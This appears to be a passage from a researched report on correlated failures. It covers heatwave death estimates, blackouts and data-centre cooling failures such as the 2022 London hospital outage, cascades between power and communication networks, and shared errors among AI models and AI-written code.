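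Callahan's team project 17,800 excess deaths across Europe in one week if the weather of August 2003 recurred with the planet 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, as it was in 2024. At 3°C, the projection rises to 32,000. Stanford University's *Study warns past heat waves would be far more lethal now* (2025) gives 9,000 for the same weather with no global warming. The team compare the two higher tolls to the worst weeks of COVID-19 in Europe. These figures are estimates of how many people would die if that weather recurred, not of how likely it is to recur.

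The journal has since published an *Author Correction* by Callahan, Trok and colleagues (2025). It changes only R² values, which measure how well predictions match data. Two values of 0.92 became 0.94 and 0.90, and the death tolls did not change.

According to the paper, adapting to heat at the pace of recent decades would prevent only about one in ten of the expected deaths in Europe. The team's study of France gives a much more hopeful estimate. After 2003, France put air conditioning in nursing homes, issued heat warnings and sent people to check on those living alone. Deaths there then rose much less in hot weather than before. If the 2003 weather returned at 1.5°C of warming, the study projects about 6,200 deaths in France, 77% fewer than the roughly 26,800 projected had nothing changed since 2003.

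The two results are compatible. France had been unusually vulnerable before 2003, so it had more room to improve, and many other countries have not taken the same measures. The French study cannot show how much each measure contributed, because it only compares death rates before and after 2003, and other changes in French society may account for part of the improvement.

### A heatwave with the power off

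All these estimates rely on death records from years when the electricity supply mostly worked. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulated a blackout during a severe past five-day heatwave in each of three US cities. In the simulation, every home lost power for 48 hours, and the supply then returned in stages over the remaining three days. US blackouts affecting at least a million customers have typically lasted about five days.

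The researchers placed a simulated population in each city's real housing stock and estimated indoor temperatures from the weather and building type. They then calculated each person's hourly heat exposure and converted it into a risk of dying or needing emergency care.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Heat deaths with power | 2 | 107 | 19 |
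| Heat deaths with the blackout | 6 | 221 | 13,250 |
| Emergency visits with power | 76 | no estimate | 260 |
| Emergency visits with the blackout | 12,540 | no estimate | 816,570 |

Stone and colleagues report that the blackout more than doubles the death rate in all three cities. In Phoenix, deaths rise about 700-fold. (They write "about 700%", which does not match their own figures.) Nearly 1% of the city's 1.4 million people die and more than half need emergency care, but the city has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds.

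The Phoenix toll is much less certain than the other two. A city of that size would normally have perhaps 150 deaths in five days, so the model implies almost 90 times the usual number. But the model uses a mortality curve based on days when the power was on, and that curve shows deaths rising by only 21% as the outdoor temperature goes from 33.3°C to 40.6°C. To use the curve, Stone and colleagues had to convert each person's exposure into the outdoor temperature that would normally cause it. In a city where almost everyone has air conditioning, outdoor heat normally has little effect on exposure, so a large rise in exposure probably converts into outdoor temperatures far above any in the records.

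The model also keeps everyone at home for all five days. In reality, some people would drive somewhere cooler, and the authorities might evacuate the frail or bring generators to cooling centres. On the other hand, the model adds no deaths for patients whom overcrowded hospitals could not treat.

As a rough check, Stone and colleagues note that about 1.6% of homeless people in the Phoenix area died of heat in 2021. This suggests that a death rate of around 1% is possible for people without cooling. But those deaths were spread over a whole summer, among people who may have been in poorer health than the average resident. The simulation is good evidence that a long blackout could kill thousands of people in Phoenix, though it doesn't reliably support any particular death toll.

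### The air-conditioning trap

With the power on, heat kills 1.3 people per 100,000 in Phoenix and 15 in Detroit, although the Phoenix heatwave is about 10°C hotter. If the power fails, the rates rise to 917 in Phoenix and 31 in Detroit. The increase is much larger in Phoenix because air conditioning protects its residents so well while the power is on, whereas many Detroit residents have no central cooling even then.

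Air conditioning involves the same trade-off as the roped ladders in the first section. It makes each household safer, but all of them now depend on the grid. If one family's unit breaks down, the family can go to a neighbour or a cooling centre, but a blackout can stop the air conditioning in both places at once.

Heat also makes blackouts more likely, because many people use air conditioning at once and raise demand. Stone and colleagues report that most major US outages happen in summer, and that the number more than doubled between 2015–16 and 2020–21. Households are therefore most likely to lose air conditioning, their main protection, when they most need it. An AI-run dispatch system would have to balance the grid on the same hot afternoons, when heat can also disable the data centre it runs on.

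Air conditioning is still worth having, since without it Phoenix would face something like the blackout toll in every severe heatwave. But falling death rates can be misleading. As a city installs more air conditioning, it records fewer heat deaths each summer, while the possible toll of a long blackout may not fall at all. Arnscheidt et al. would call this latent risk, since it stays hidden until the power fails.

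Some protection works without electricity. In the Phoenix simulation, reflective roofs on every building cut blackout deaths by 66%, to about 4,500, and trees shading half of the city's streets cut them by 27%. These estimates depend on the same uncertain curve.

The European estimates don't account for a blackout during a heatwave. Air conditioning is less common in European homes than in Phoenix, so losing power would probably add fewer deaths in Europe. But as Europe relies more on cooling to adapt, its past death records will become less useful for estimating how many people would die in a heatwave without power.

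### How far this is from a global catastrophe

Heat deaths would reach the global-catastrophe threshold of some 800 million after about 16,000 summers like that of 2026 in the 854 cities, or 25,000 weeks like the worst one that Callahan's team projects at 3°C of warming.

If every community on Earth lost 0.9% of its people at the same time, as Phoenix did in the simulation, about 75 million would die, less than a tenth of the threshold. That would require a worldwide blackout during heatwaves as severe as those in the Arizona desert, though most places have a milder climate. A longer blackout would kill more people, but to reach the threshold it would have to be more than ten times as deadly everywhere.

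Past deaths may be a poor guide to how many people would die in much hotter conditions. Matthews and colleagues warn that deaths could rise very steeply once heat exceeds what healthy bodies can tolerate across large populated areas. Delhi, with more than 30 million people, would have about 40 hours of uncompensable heat for young adults each year at 2°C of warming, and more than 550 at 4°C. Even if everyone in Delhi died, the death toll would be less than 4% of the threshold.

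Direct heat deaths could therefore reach the threshold only if fatal heat covered a large part of the inhabited world and most people there had no way to cool down. To reach it, a regional heatwave, or even simultaneous heatwaves on several continents, would have to kill most victims indirectly, by disrupting food, water, medical care and other services people need to survive.

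## Power, cooling and data centres as shared dependencies

A heatwave can stop services that have little to do with the weather, because most of them run on computers, which need electricity and cooling. Heat strains both at once. A city's grid dispatch, hospital triage and weather warnings could come from three companies and still rely on one substation and one cooling plant.

### From hot weather to a stopped server

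A heatwave first raises demand for power, as households turn up their air conditioning and data centres use more power to cool the same servers. The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026) quotes Mishal Thadani, head of the software company Rhizome, as saying that cooling takes about 40% of a data centre's energy even at normal temperatures. That is high for a modern site. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives about 7% for efficient large centres and over 30% for less efficient ones.

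Electricity supply falls on the same hot afternoons. Hot air is thinner, so a gas turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. Plants that draw cooling water from rivers may have to cut output when the water is too warm or too low. Overhead lines expand and sag, and hot air cools them less, so operators have to limit the current. The News International reports that temperatures of up to 38°C in Turin in May put thermal stress on the city's underground cables and led to frequent blackouts.

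Chillers carry heat from the server halls to the outside air. The minimum work this takes is proportional to the temperature gap between them, so with a hall at 20°C it doubles when the outside air warms from 30°C to 40°C. Real chillers work across a wider gap, because their refrigerant has to be colder than the hall and hotter than the outside air. With a margin of 10°C at each end, the same warming raises the minimum by a third. A site that draws 100 megawatts would then need about 113 if it had been using 40 for cooling, or about 102 if it had been using seven.

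A chiller can also shut down in hot weather. Its refrigerant releases heat through an outdoor condenser, and hotter air raises the refrigerant's pressure. Above a set pressure, a safety switch stops the chiller. The remaining chillers then have to take on its load, which pushes them closer to their own limits.

Once cooling stops, the servers keep producing heat, and a hall can become dangerously hot within two or three hours. Staff can shut the machines down in an orderly way, which protects the data, or leave them running until they shut themselves down or break. Either way, every service that runs on them stops.

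The grid does not have to fail for this to happen. In London in July 2022, the trouble began at the chillers.

### Two hospital data centres on one hot afternoon

Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital in London each had a data centre, and each centre was the other's backup. Both failed on 19 July 2022, when the city reached 40.3°C. The health service trust that runs the two hospitals published a review with a detailed timeline (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023).

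| Time | Guy's | St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26°C | |
| 12:05 | | Sensor near the condensers shows rising temperatures |
| 12:18 | First cooling unit trips; a cluster of 17 trips follows over 40 minutes | |
| 13:30 | | Staff try to hose the condensers with cold water, but struggle to connect the hose |
| 13:34 | Staff begin a controlled shutdown | |
| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the condensers; the hall is at 45°C | |
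| 14:16 | Hall reaches 50.3°C | Hall reaches 36.2°C; disk or controller faults stop email alerts |
| 14:22 | | Reports of numerous disk failures |
| 17:20 | Temperature back to normal | Temperature back to normal |

The backup plan was to move systems from the failing centre to the other one. Staff at Guy's prepared to do this during the afternoon, but by then the storage at St Thomas' was failing as well. The centres were less than two miles apart, and the trust had no live backup if both failed.

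The heat affected the two sites differently. At Guy's, it overwhelmed the cooling units, which dated from 2006. The company that serviced them said they were designed for outside air at 32°C, although they could run above that for short periods. The units at St Thomas' were specified for 45°C, but their condensers stood in a space under a building, where they drew in much of their own hot exhaust. Although the hall there stayed within the manufacturer's temperature limits, the storage system still broke down.

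The review could not separate the effects of heat, dry air and old equipment at St Thomas'. Another shelf of equipment in the same centre recorded 43°C shortly after one o'clock and kept working, which suggests that age mattered.

Heat also caused more disk failures than the storage system's redundancy could handle. The system grouped its disks in sets of 20 to 22, and each set could survive the loss of any two. If each disk in a set of 22 has a 1% chance of failing on a given afternoon, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more is about 1 in 750. If heat raises each disk's chance of failing to 10%, that chance rises to 38%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a modest weakness in every part can remove most of the benefit of having spares. The manufacturer had listed the size of the sets as a factor in the failure, but the review did not find that it was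 a material one.

Both centres had coped with earlier hot days, when temperatures reached 37°C in 2018, 38°C in 2019 and 36°C in 2020. On 18 July 2022, the day before the failure, London reached 37°C and the hall at St Thomas' rose only to 26.5°C. A correlation calculated from those days would have shown no connection between the centres, but both failed on 19 July, when it was two or three degrees hotter.

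The preparations also overlooked Guy's because it had never had a problem. A cooling unit at St Thomas' had tripped in hot weather before some improvements in 2018, so the warning email of 15 July 2022 told staff to watch that site and perhaps hose its condensers. The email did not mention Guy's, and hosing there therefore started late, after confusion about where to find water on the roof.

The failure disabled most of the clinical software among the trust's 371 IT systems. The data centre at Guy's was running again the next morning, but recovering the services took weeks, partly because the recovery instructions were on a damaged server at St Thomas'. During the two worst weeks, the trust carried out 71% of its usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. By January 2023, its reviewers had attributed no deaths or severe harm to the outage. They had found one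 case of moderate harm, in which a patient missed a transplant when organs became available but later received one.

### Hospitals and data centres that kept working

Other sites kept running in the same heat. Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals belonged to the same trust but used separate data centres, and they lost no systems directly. Google had a cooling failure in one London building that afternoon, according to IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2022), a copy of the company's notice. Its other London facilities kept operating. Separate cooling plants probably helped in both cases, but neither source reports how close the surviving sites came to their limits.

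In late June 2026, chillers stopped at the data centre of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026), which relays a report from the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. Rising temperatures disrupted digital systems and affected operating theatres and diagnostics, and the hospital postponed some planned care. The outside temperature was around 35°C or more. The account gives no timeline and does not explain why the chillers stopped, so it supports much less detailed conclusions than the London review.

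Portsmouth was one of at least three English hospitals to declare critical incidents in that heat, along with Norwich and Southampton, according to Haberler's *İngiltere'de aşırı sıcaklar nedeniyle 3 hastanede "kritik durum" ilan edildi* (2026). Kureen (2026) reported in *Critical Incident Declared Across Hampshire And Isle Of Wight NHS* that a declaration on 25 June covered the health service across both areas. A hospital that loses its computers therefore cannot assume that its neighbours will have room for its patients.

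Newer cooling seems to have protected some sites. Parry (2026), in *MRI scanners put out of action due to heatwave (UK)*, reports that scanners stopped at one of Bedford's hospital sites because its older cooling could not control temperature and humidity. Scanners at the same trust's newer diagnostic centre in Bedford and its hospital in Luton kept running. Cooling equipment has to keep air from becoming either too humid or too dry. The trust blamed humid air for the Bedford failure, and very dry air may have contributed to the disk failures at St Thomas'.

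Other hospitals lost part of their cooling and managed with what was left. *Hospital theatres back up and running after heatwave woes* (Morel, 2026) reports that a fault in a chilled-water unit in May closed three of seven operating theatres at Jersey's hospital, but emergency and maternity care continued. *Royal Derby heatwave struggles* (Bisknell, 2026) describes how Royal Derby Hospital gave air conditioning to those who needed it most. A data hall cannot ration cooling as easily as a ward can unless its operators have decided beforehand which servers to switch off first.

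### How many data centres are at risk

First Street, a climate-risk data company, examined 97 markets and estimated in June 2026 that 79% of the world's data-centre capacity faces elevated risk from acute climate hazards. The News International gives flooding, extreme winds and wildfires as examples, but does not mention heat. ServerNews lists northern Virginia, Johor in Malaysia and Marseille among the places in First Street's highest risk category.

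"Elevated risk" classifies exposure, not the chance of failure in a given year. A well-built site in a windy place could count towards the 79% of capacity and still be very reliable. Neither news report gives the threshold that First Street used. First Street has a commercial interest in showing that climate risk matters to investors, which is a reason to find the threshold before relying on the figure.

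Hale (2026), in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard*, reports another measure of exposure, with more than half of data centre capacity at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress.

Over three years, severe weather caused a third of the losses under the insurer Zurich's US policies for data centres under construction. These losses are only weak evidence about outages, because a half-built site is easier to damage than a finished one.

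None of these figures measures how likely data centres are to fail together. If every site had elevated risk but storms and fires struck them independently, keeping copies of a service in two places would still protect it well. The risk of joint failure depends on where the copies are. According to The News International, 64% of the data centres under construction in 2026 are outside traditional clusters such as northern Virginia, often in places more exposed to tornadoes and hail. Spreading out this way could cause more individual failures but make it less likely that one event disables a large share of capacity.

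### What regions and zones separate

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, typically around one city, and divide each region into availability zones. Each zone has its own buildings, power and cooling, so a fire or a broken chiller should affect only one zone. A service with copies in two zones should survive the loss of either, and one with copies in two regions should survive a disaster that covers a whole city.

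Zones in one cloud region have to be fairly close together to keep copies of data synchronised, so they share the weather and usually the regional grid. During a heatwave, their independence depends on how much spare cooling each has. Google's London zones stayed independent in the July 2022 heatwave, when only one of them lost capacity.

Google Cloud (2026) traces a Google outage in the Netherlands on 16 July 2026 to the electricity supply. The fault occurred at about 1:24 a.m. local time. After the cooling stopped, heat from the servers raised the temperature in a data hall to 44°C. Google Cloud does not list hot weather as a cause, although the outage happened in midsummer.

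The trigger was a three-millisecond voltage drop on both of the site's power feeds. Breakers cut off both feeds, and the site switched to diesel backup. The switch worked on side B, but electrical components failed on side A. Three rows of machines then tried to switch to side B. Two succeeded, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost power.

The voltage drop also knocked out the chillers' controller, which then failed to restart the water pumps. The chillers had electricity but no water flowing through them, so they shut down. Construction work had put the spare cooling out of service. Two hours after the voltage drop, the hall passed the safe temperature limit, and staff started shutting down whatever they could still reach.

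This outage involved all three kinds of joint failure from the first section. The voltage drop was a common cause, the pumps and chillers failed in a cascade, and the construction work was a coincidence. Staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps to manual control.

Service interruptions lasted almost 15 hours in total but affected few customers. Google Cloud counts 20 affected customers for one service and nine for another. According to an analysis by The Register, summarised in ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026), the more general problem was that Google had told customers to spread their work over several zones while running some important services from a single data centre. Customers often cannot find out which services depend on a single data centre, so they may be paying for two copies that rely on the same building.

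### Two controllers with the same mistake

A bigger failure followed in London on 20 October 2026, this time without hot weather. One of Google's three London zones lost power even though it had two utility feeds, batteries, generators and a pair of redundant controllers to start the generators. Google Cloud (2026) explains why these backups were not enough.

Staff had disconnected feed B for repairs, leaving the site on feed A. At 6:53 a.m. an underground cable outside the site failed, and feed A lost power. The generators should have started, but the controllers measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers and did not check whether the breakers were closed. Feed B still had voltage up to its open breaker, so both controllers detected a normal supply and neither started the generators.

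Both controllers used the same sensors and ran the same logic, so a third copy would have made no difference. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, identifies this overlap as the weakness.

The site's staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controllers blocked that too because of the same voltage reading. The batteries ran out at about 7:00, seven minutes after the cable failed. Staff brought in power from a standby supply at 7:54.

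The failure then spread to the two zones that had never lost power, because software sent them the lost zone's work and they did not have enough spare capacity for all of it. If three zones can each handle 100 units of work, each runs at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other two have 240 units to do but can handle only 200, so a sixth of the work cannot be done. For the other two to absorb all of a failed zone's work, each zone must normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity.

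Some services in the surviving zones also kept sending requests to the failed zone and waiting for replies that never came. A storage system that keeps copies in two zones did not always switch over, because this failure unfolded in a different order from earlier ones. Affected customers included the online bank Revolut, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026). Products with resources in the failed zone included Vertex AI Workbench, which developers use to build AI models.

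Running systems in distant regions, such as Frankfurt and Melbourne, protects them from overheating together, but not from a faulty update that both receive. On 14 July 2026, Google customers in Australia and Germany had communication failures between their sites at the same time. They used "stretched clusters", which spread a service over two zones so that it can survive the loss of one. The disruption lasted 10 hours and 40 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). It was caused by one update of the network configuration, according to Pingoru's *Incident affecting VMWare engine* (2026), a copy of Google's report.

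*Beyond Downtime*, a CACM blog post for the computing society ACM, uses a Google disruption in June 2025 to show how one fault in a cloud platform can spread to thousands of services.

### Networks that need each other

Power and communication networks depend on each other. Phone exchanges and data centres need electricity, and grid operators need communications to monitor and control power stations. Kolt and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which a power cut causes an internet outage that causes more power cuts.

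Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) analysed such loops mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their model has two networks of nodes, such as power stations and internet servers, and each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

Suppose some power stations fail. The servers that depend on them stop, which breaks the internet into pieces. Servers in the smaller pieces stop too, and so do the power stations that depend on those servers. This breaks up the grid further, and the process repeats until the damage stops spreading or nothing works.

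If both networks have random links, with an average of k links per node, a simple equation gives the final result. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share that still work at the end. For a single network,

P = p(1 − e<sup>−kP</sup>)

and for two coupled networks,

P = p(1 − e<sup>−kP</sup>)²

The square appears because a node now needs a connection to the main cluster in both networks. With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

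| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when three-quarters of its nodes are gone. The coupled pair looks only slightly weaker at first, then collapses completely when the initial damage rises from 38% to 39%.

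In a single network, halving a small cluster roughly halves the chance that any given node connects to it, so the cluster can persist if its nodes have enough links. In coupled networks, a node must connect to the cluster in both networks, and halving the cluster cuts that chance to about a quarter. Below a certain size, each loss therefore causes a larger one, and no small cluster can survive.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make single networks more resistant to random failures, make coupled networks more fragile. A hub can depend on a poorly connected partner, and when that partner fails, the hub fails too.

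### The Italian blackout and later corrections

Buldyrev's team illustrated the model with maps of Italy's power and internet networks. They said that in the blackout of 28 September 2003, failing power stations shut down internet nodes, which caused more power stations to fail.

The blackout began when a Swiss power line supplying Italy discharged into a tree. Other lines took up its load, and a second one failed about 25 minutes later. Italy then lost its connections to the rest of Europe, and within about two and a half minutes its grid collapsed, cutting off some 56 million people. The European grid operators' investigation attributed the collapse to overloaded lines, a slow response and power stations that disconnected too early. This explanation does not require an internet failure, so the blackout is a convincing example of a cascade within a grid but a much weaker example of a cascade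 between two networks.

Later studies narrowed the mathematical result. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that a coupled pair of networks degrades gradually if few enough nodes in each depend on the other. In 2011, Son, Grassberger and Paczuski confirmed the abrupt collapse for random networks but found a gradual one for regular grids in which each node depended on a partner in the same place. Li and colleagues found in 2012 that the collapse of such grids becomes abrupt if partners can be more than about eight grid steps apart. Abrupt collapse may therefore be more likely when substations rely on distant cloud regions than when they rely on servers next door.

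A more basic objection is that the model leaves out two effects. When a line fails, its current moves at once to other lines, sometimes far away, and may overload them. Communications can also stop a cascade by letting operators reduce demand before more lines trip. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) included both effects in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. In all but their most extreme case, coupling a grid more closely to its communications made it less vulnerable.

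These results disagree less than they seem to, because Buldyrev's model includes only the ways one network can harm the other, while Korkali's team also includes the ways it can help. A connected grid is safer if communications survive a power failure long enough to be useful, but if they stop within minutes, operators lose the control they have come to depend on.

### AI that controls its own power supply

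AI-run grid dispatch would add a circular dependency, because the software would keep the grid stable while the grid powered the servers running the software. Grid operators now use AI mostly for advice, so this loop is largely a future one, though its parts already exist.

The danger of such a loop depends on how much each round adds to the shortfall compared with the round before. Suppose a dispatch error leaves the city 100 megawatts short, and the resulting power cuts disable sensors and servers, which increases the shortfall. If each round adds half as much as the one before, starting with another 50 megawatts, the total approaches 200 megawatts. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total approaches 1,000 megawatts. If each adds at least as much as the one before, the shortfall grows until something breaks the loop or the whole grid is down.

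Batteries and generators normally break this loop. A data centre with working backup power keeps running through a power cut, so the first round causes no further failures. But heat can weaken several of these protections on the same day. When a generator failed to start in the London outage in October, an operator would have had about seven minutes to take over from an AI system in that building.

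Computing services can stay down long after power returns. The London zone lost power for about 80 minutes, but Google needed nearly five more hours to bring back 99.5% of its virtual machines there, largely because many storage devices needed repair after shutting down abruptly. If a grid needed those machines to restore power, and the machines needed the grid, neither could restart without the other. Grid operators already keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity. AI-run dispatch would need an equivalent, such as a small independent computer at the control centre or staff who can dispatch power without the AI.

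Data centres can also disturb the grid when they switch to backup power to protect themselves. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused many of them to do this, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within a couple of minutes, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. A sudden surplus of power can damage equipment, just as a shortage can. Each data centre worked as designed, but many switched at the same time because they had similar settings.

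Faulty measurements can also cause power cuts. On 5 July 2026 the Dutch grid operator Enexis cut off 18,000 customers in Tilburg to prevent an overload that did not exist. A faulty meter had shown five times the real load, according to Nieuws.nl's *Stroomuitval Tilburg* (2026). An AI dispatcher that relied on such a reading could make the same mistake, and if it cut off its own data centre, it would be unable to correct the error.

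The loop through cooling water, described in the first section, works more slowly. A bad command to the pumps could eventually overheat the servers that issued it, but a full storage tank gives people hours to notice. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems with few outside connections to pose less severe risks. A tank has a similar effect because it delays the next failure. In a long heatwave, however, the tank may already be low because people and cooling plants have been drawing on the same supply for days.

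## Why different AI systems make the same mistakes

Separate buildings, power and cooling do not protect AI systems from a mistake they all make. The two generator controllers in Google's London zone failed together because both ran the same logic. Systems from competing companies can also make the same mistakes, because developers build them from many of the same materials.

### What the systems share

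The most widely shared material is training data. Developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, on overlapping collections of public text and code, so an error that is common in those collections can reach many models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in the language C. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

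Two companies may adapt the same base model, and both products can then inherit its weaknesses. Developers also copy one another's methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this could make models alike because developers build them on the same basic architecture, the transformer, and adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

AI systems can also share dependencies outside the model. Several products may use the same software library, search the same documents, or work from the same instructions. If an instruction is ambiguous, they may all misread it in the same way. Buying from a second supplier removes some of these shared dependencies, but Ghanem warns that the two suppliers' models usually still share training data.

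### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Shared misreadings are older than AI. Eckhardt and Lee used mathematics to question the hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known practical test of that hope, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal without communicating.

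The program checks a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions and combines the results to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim covered only "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", according to a passage quoted by the engineer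 Jack Ganssle.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and test software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed.

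At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of that expected number comes from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the gap would be wider, with about 30 expected and at least 419 observed.

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

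The specification caused a smaller group of failures because it did not make clear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the comparison routine allowed a small tolerance, so the two choices gave different answers in very close cases. A clearer specification would have prevented these failures, but it might not have prevented the circle fault, which was a mistake in geometry.

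### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, taking the majority answer in each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The published counts fit together exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group that includes at least two of those 18 then fails on those inputs, and there are 5,406 such groups. Another 46 groups fail because they include two programs that share a different fault. That makes 5,452 failing groups and leaves 11,844 that do not fail.

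| | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| The same, leaving out the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Chance of failing on one of the 419 inputs | 38% | 31% |

Voting works very well against the one program with thousands of failures of its own, because the other two programs in its group outvote it. It does little against the circle fault, because more than a third of the programs had it. Voting among AI-written programs is useful, as Ron and colleagues say, but much of the improvement in their average comes from outvoting that one program.

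A group of systems that never failed in a million tests could still have a failure rate of up to about three in a million. A controller that makes one decision per second would make a million decisions in under 12 days. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can show that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates safety-critical software needs.

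Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language, and rewording the request made almost no difference.

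Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They looked at the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Programs that fail differently in testing can therefore still share a weakness.

### How to measure shared errors

Language models answer many kinds of questions, so researchers need a measure of similarity that works beyond programming. Simple agreement is a poor measure because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

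*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. But a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, also gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

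Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from overall agreement and subtract what chance would produce:

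similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two 90%-accurate models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

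*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of three leading models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can be correlated even when the models share no misconception. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

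### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise in similarity.

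In programming, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker ones tended to make the same simple errors. Yet several programs written by one strong model failed on much the same tests.

The type of task may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the questions a strong model still gets wrong are likely to include trick questions and questions with faulty answer keys, which other strong models also get wrong. A program can go wrong in many more ways, and a strong model avoids the common ones. However, Nogueira and colleagues tested only a few strong models and none of the largest systems of the time. It is therefore still unclear whether shared error grows with capability, and the answer may differ between tasks.

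Even if it does grow, joint failures may become rarer. If two models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their successors are each wrong only 5% of the time but the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. Users are better off, but the rate of shared errors is now about 12 times what it would be if the errors were independent, up from about twice for the old pair.

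### Mixing models from different families

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested the common advice to pair models from different developers. They asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true and measured how often two models accepted the same false statement. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

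With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving the error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%. Choosing a second model that is more diverse but less accurate can therefore easily increase joint errors.

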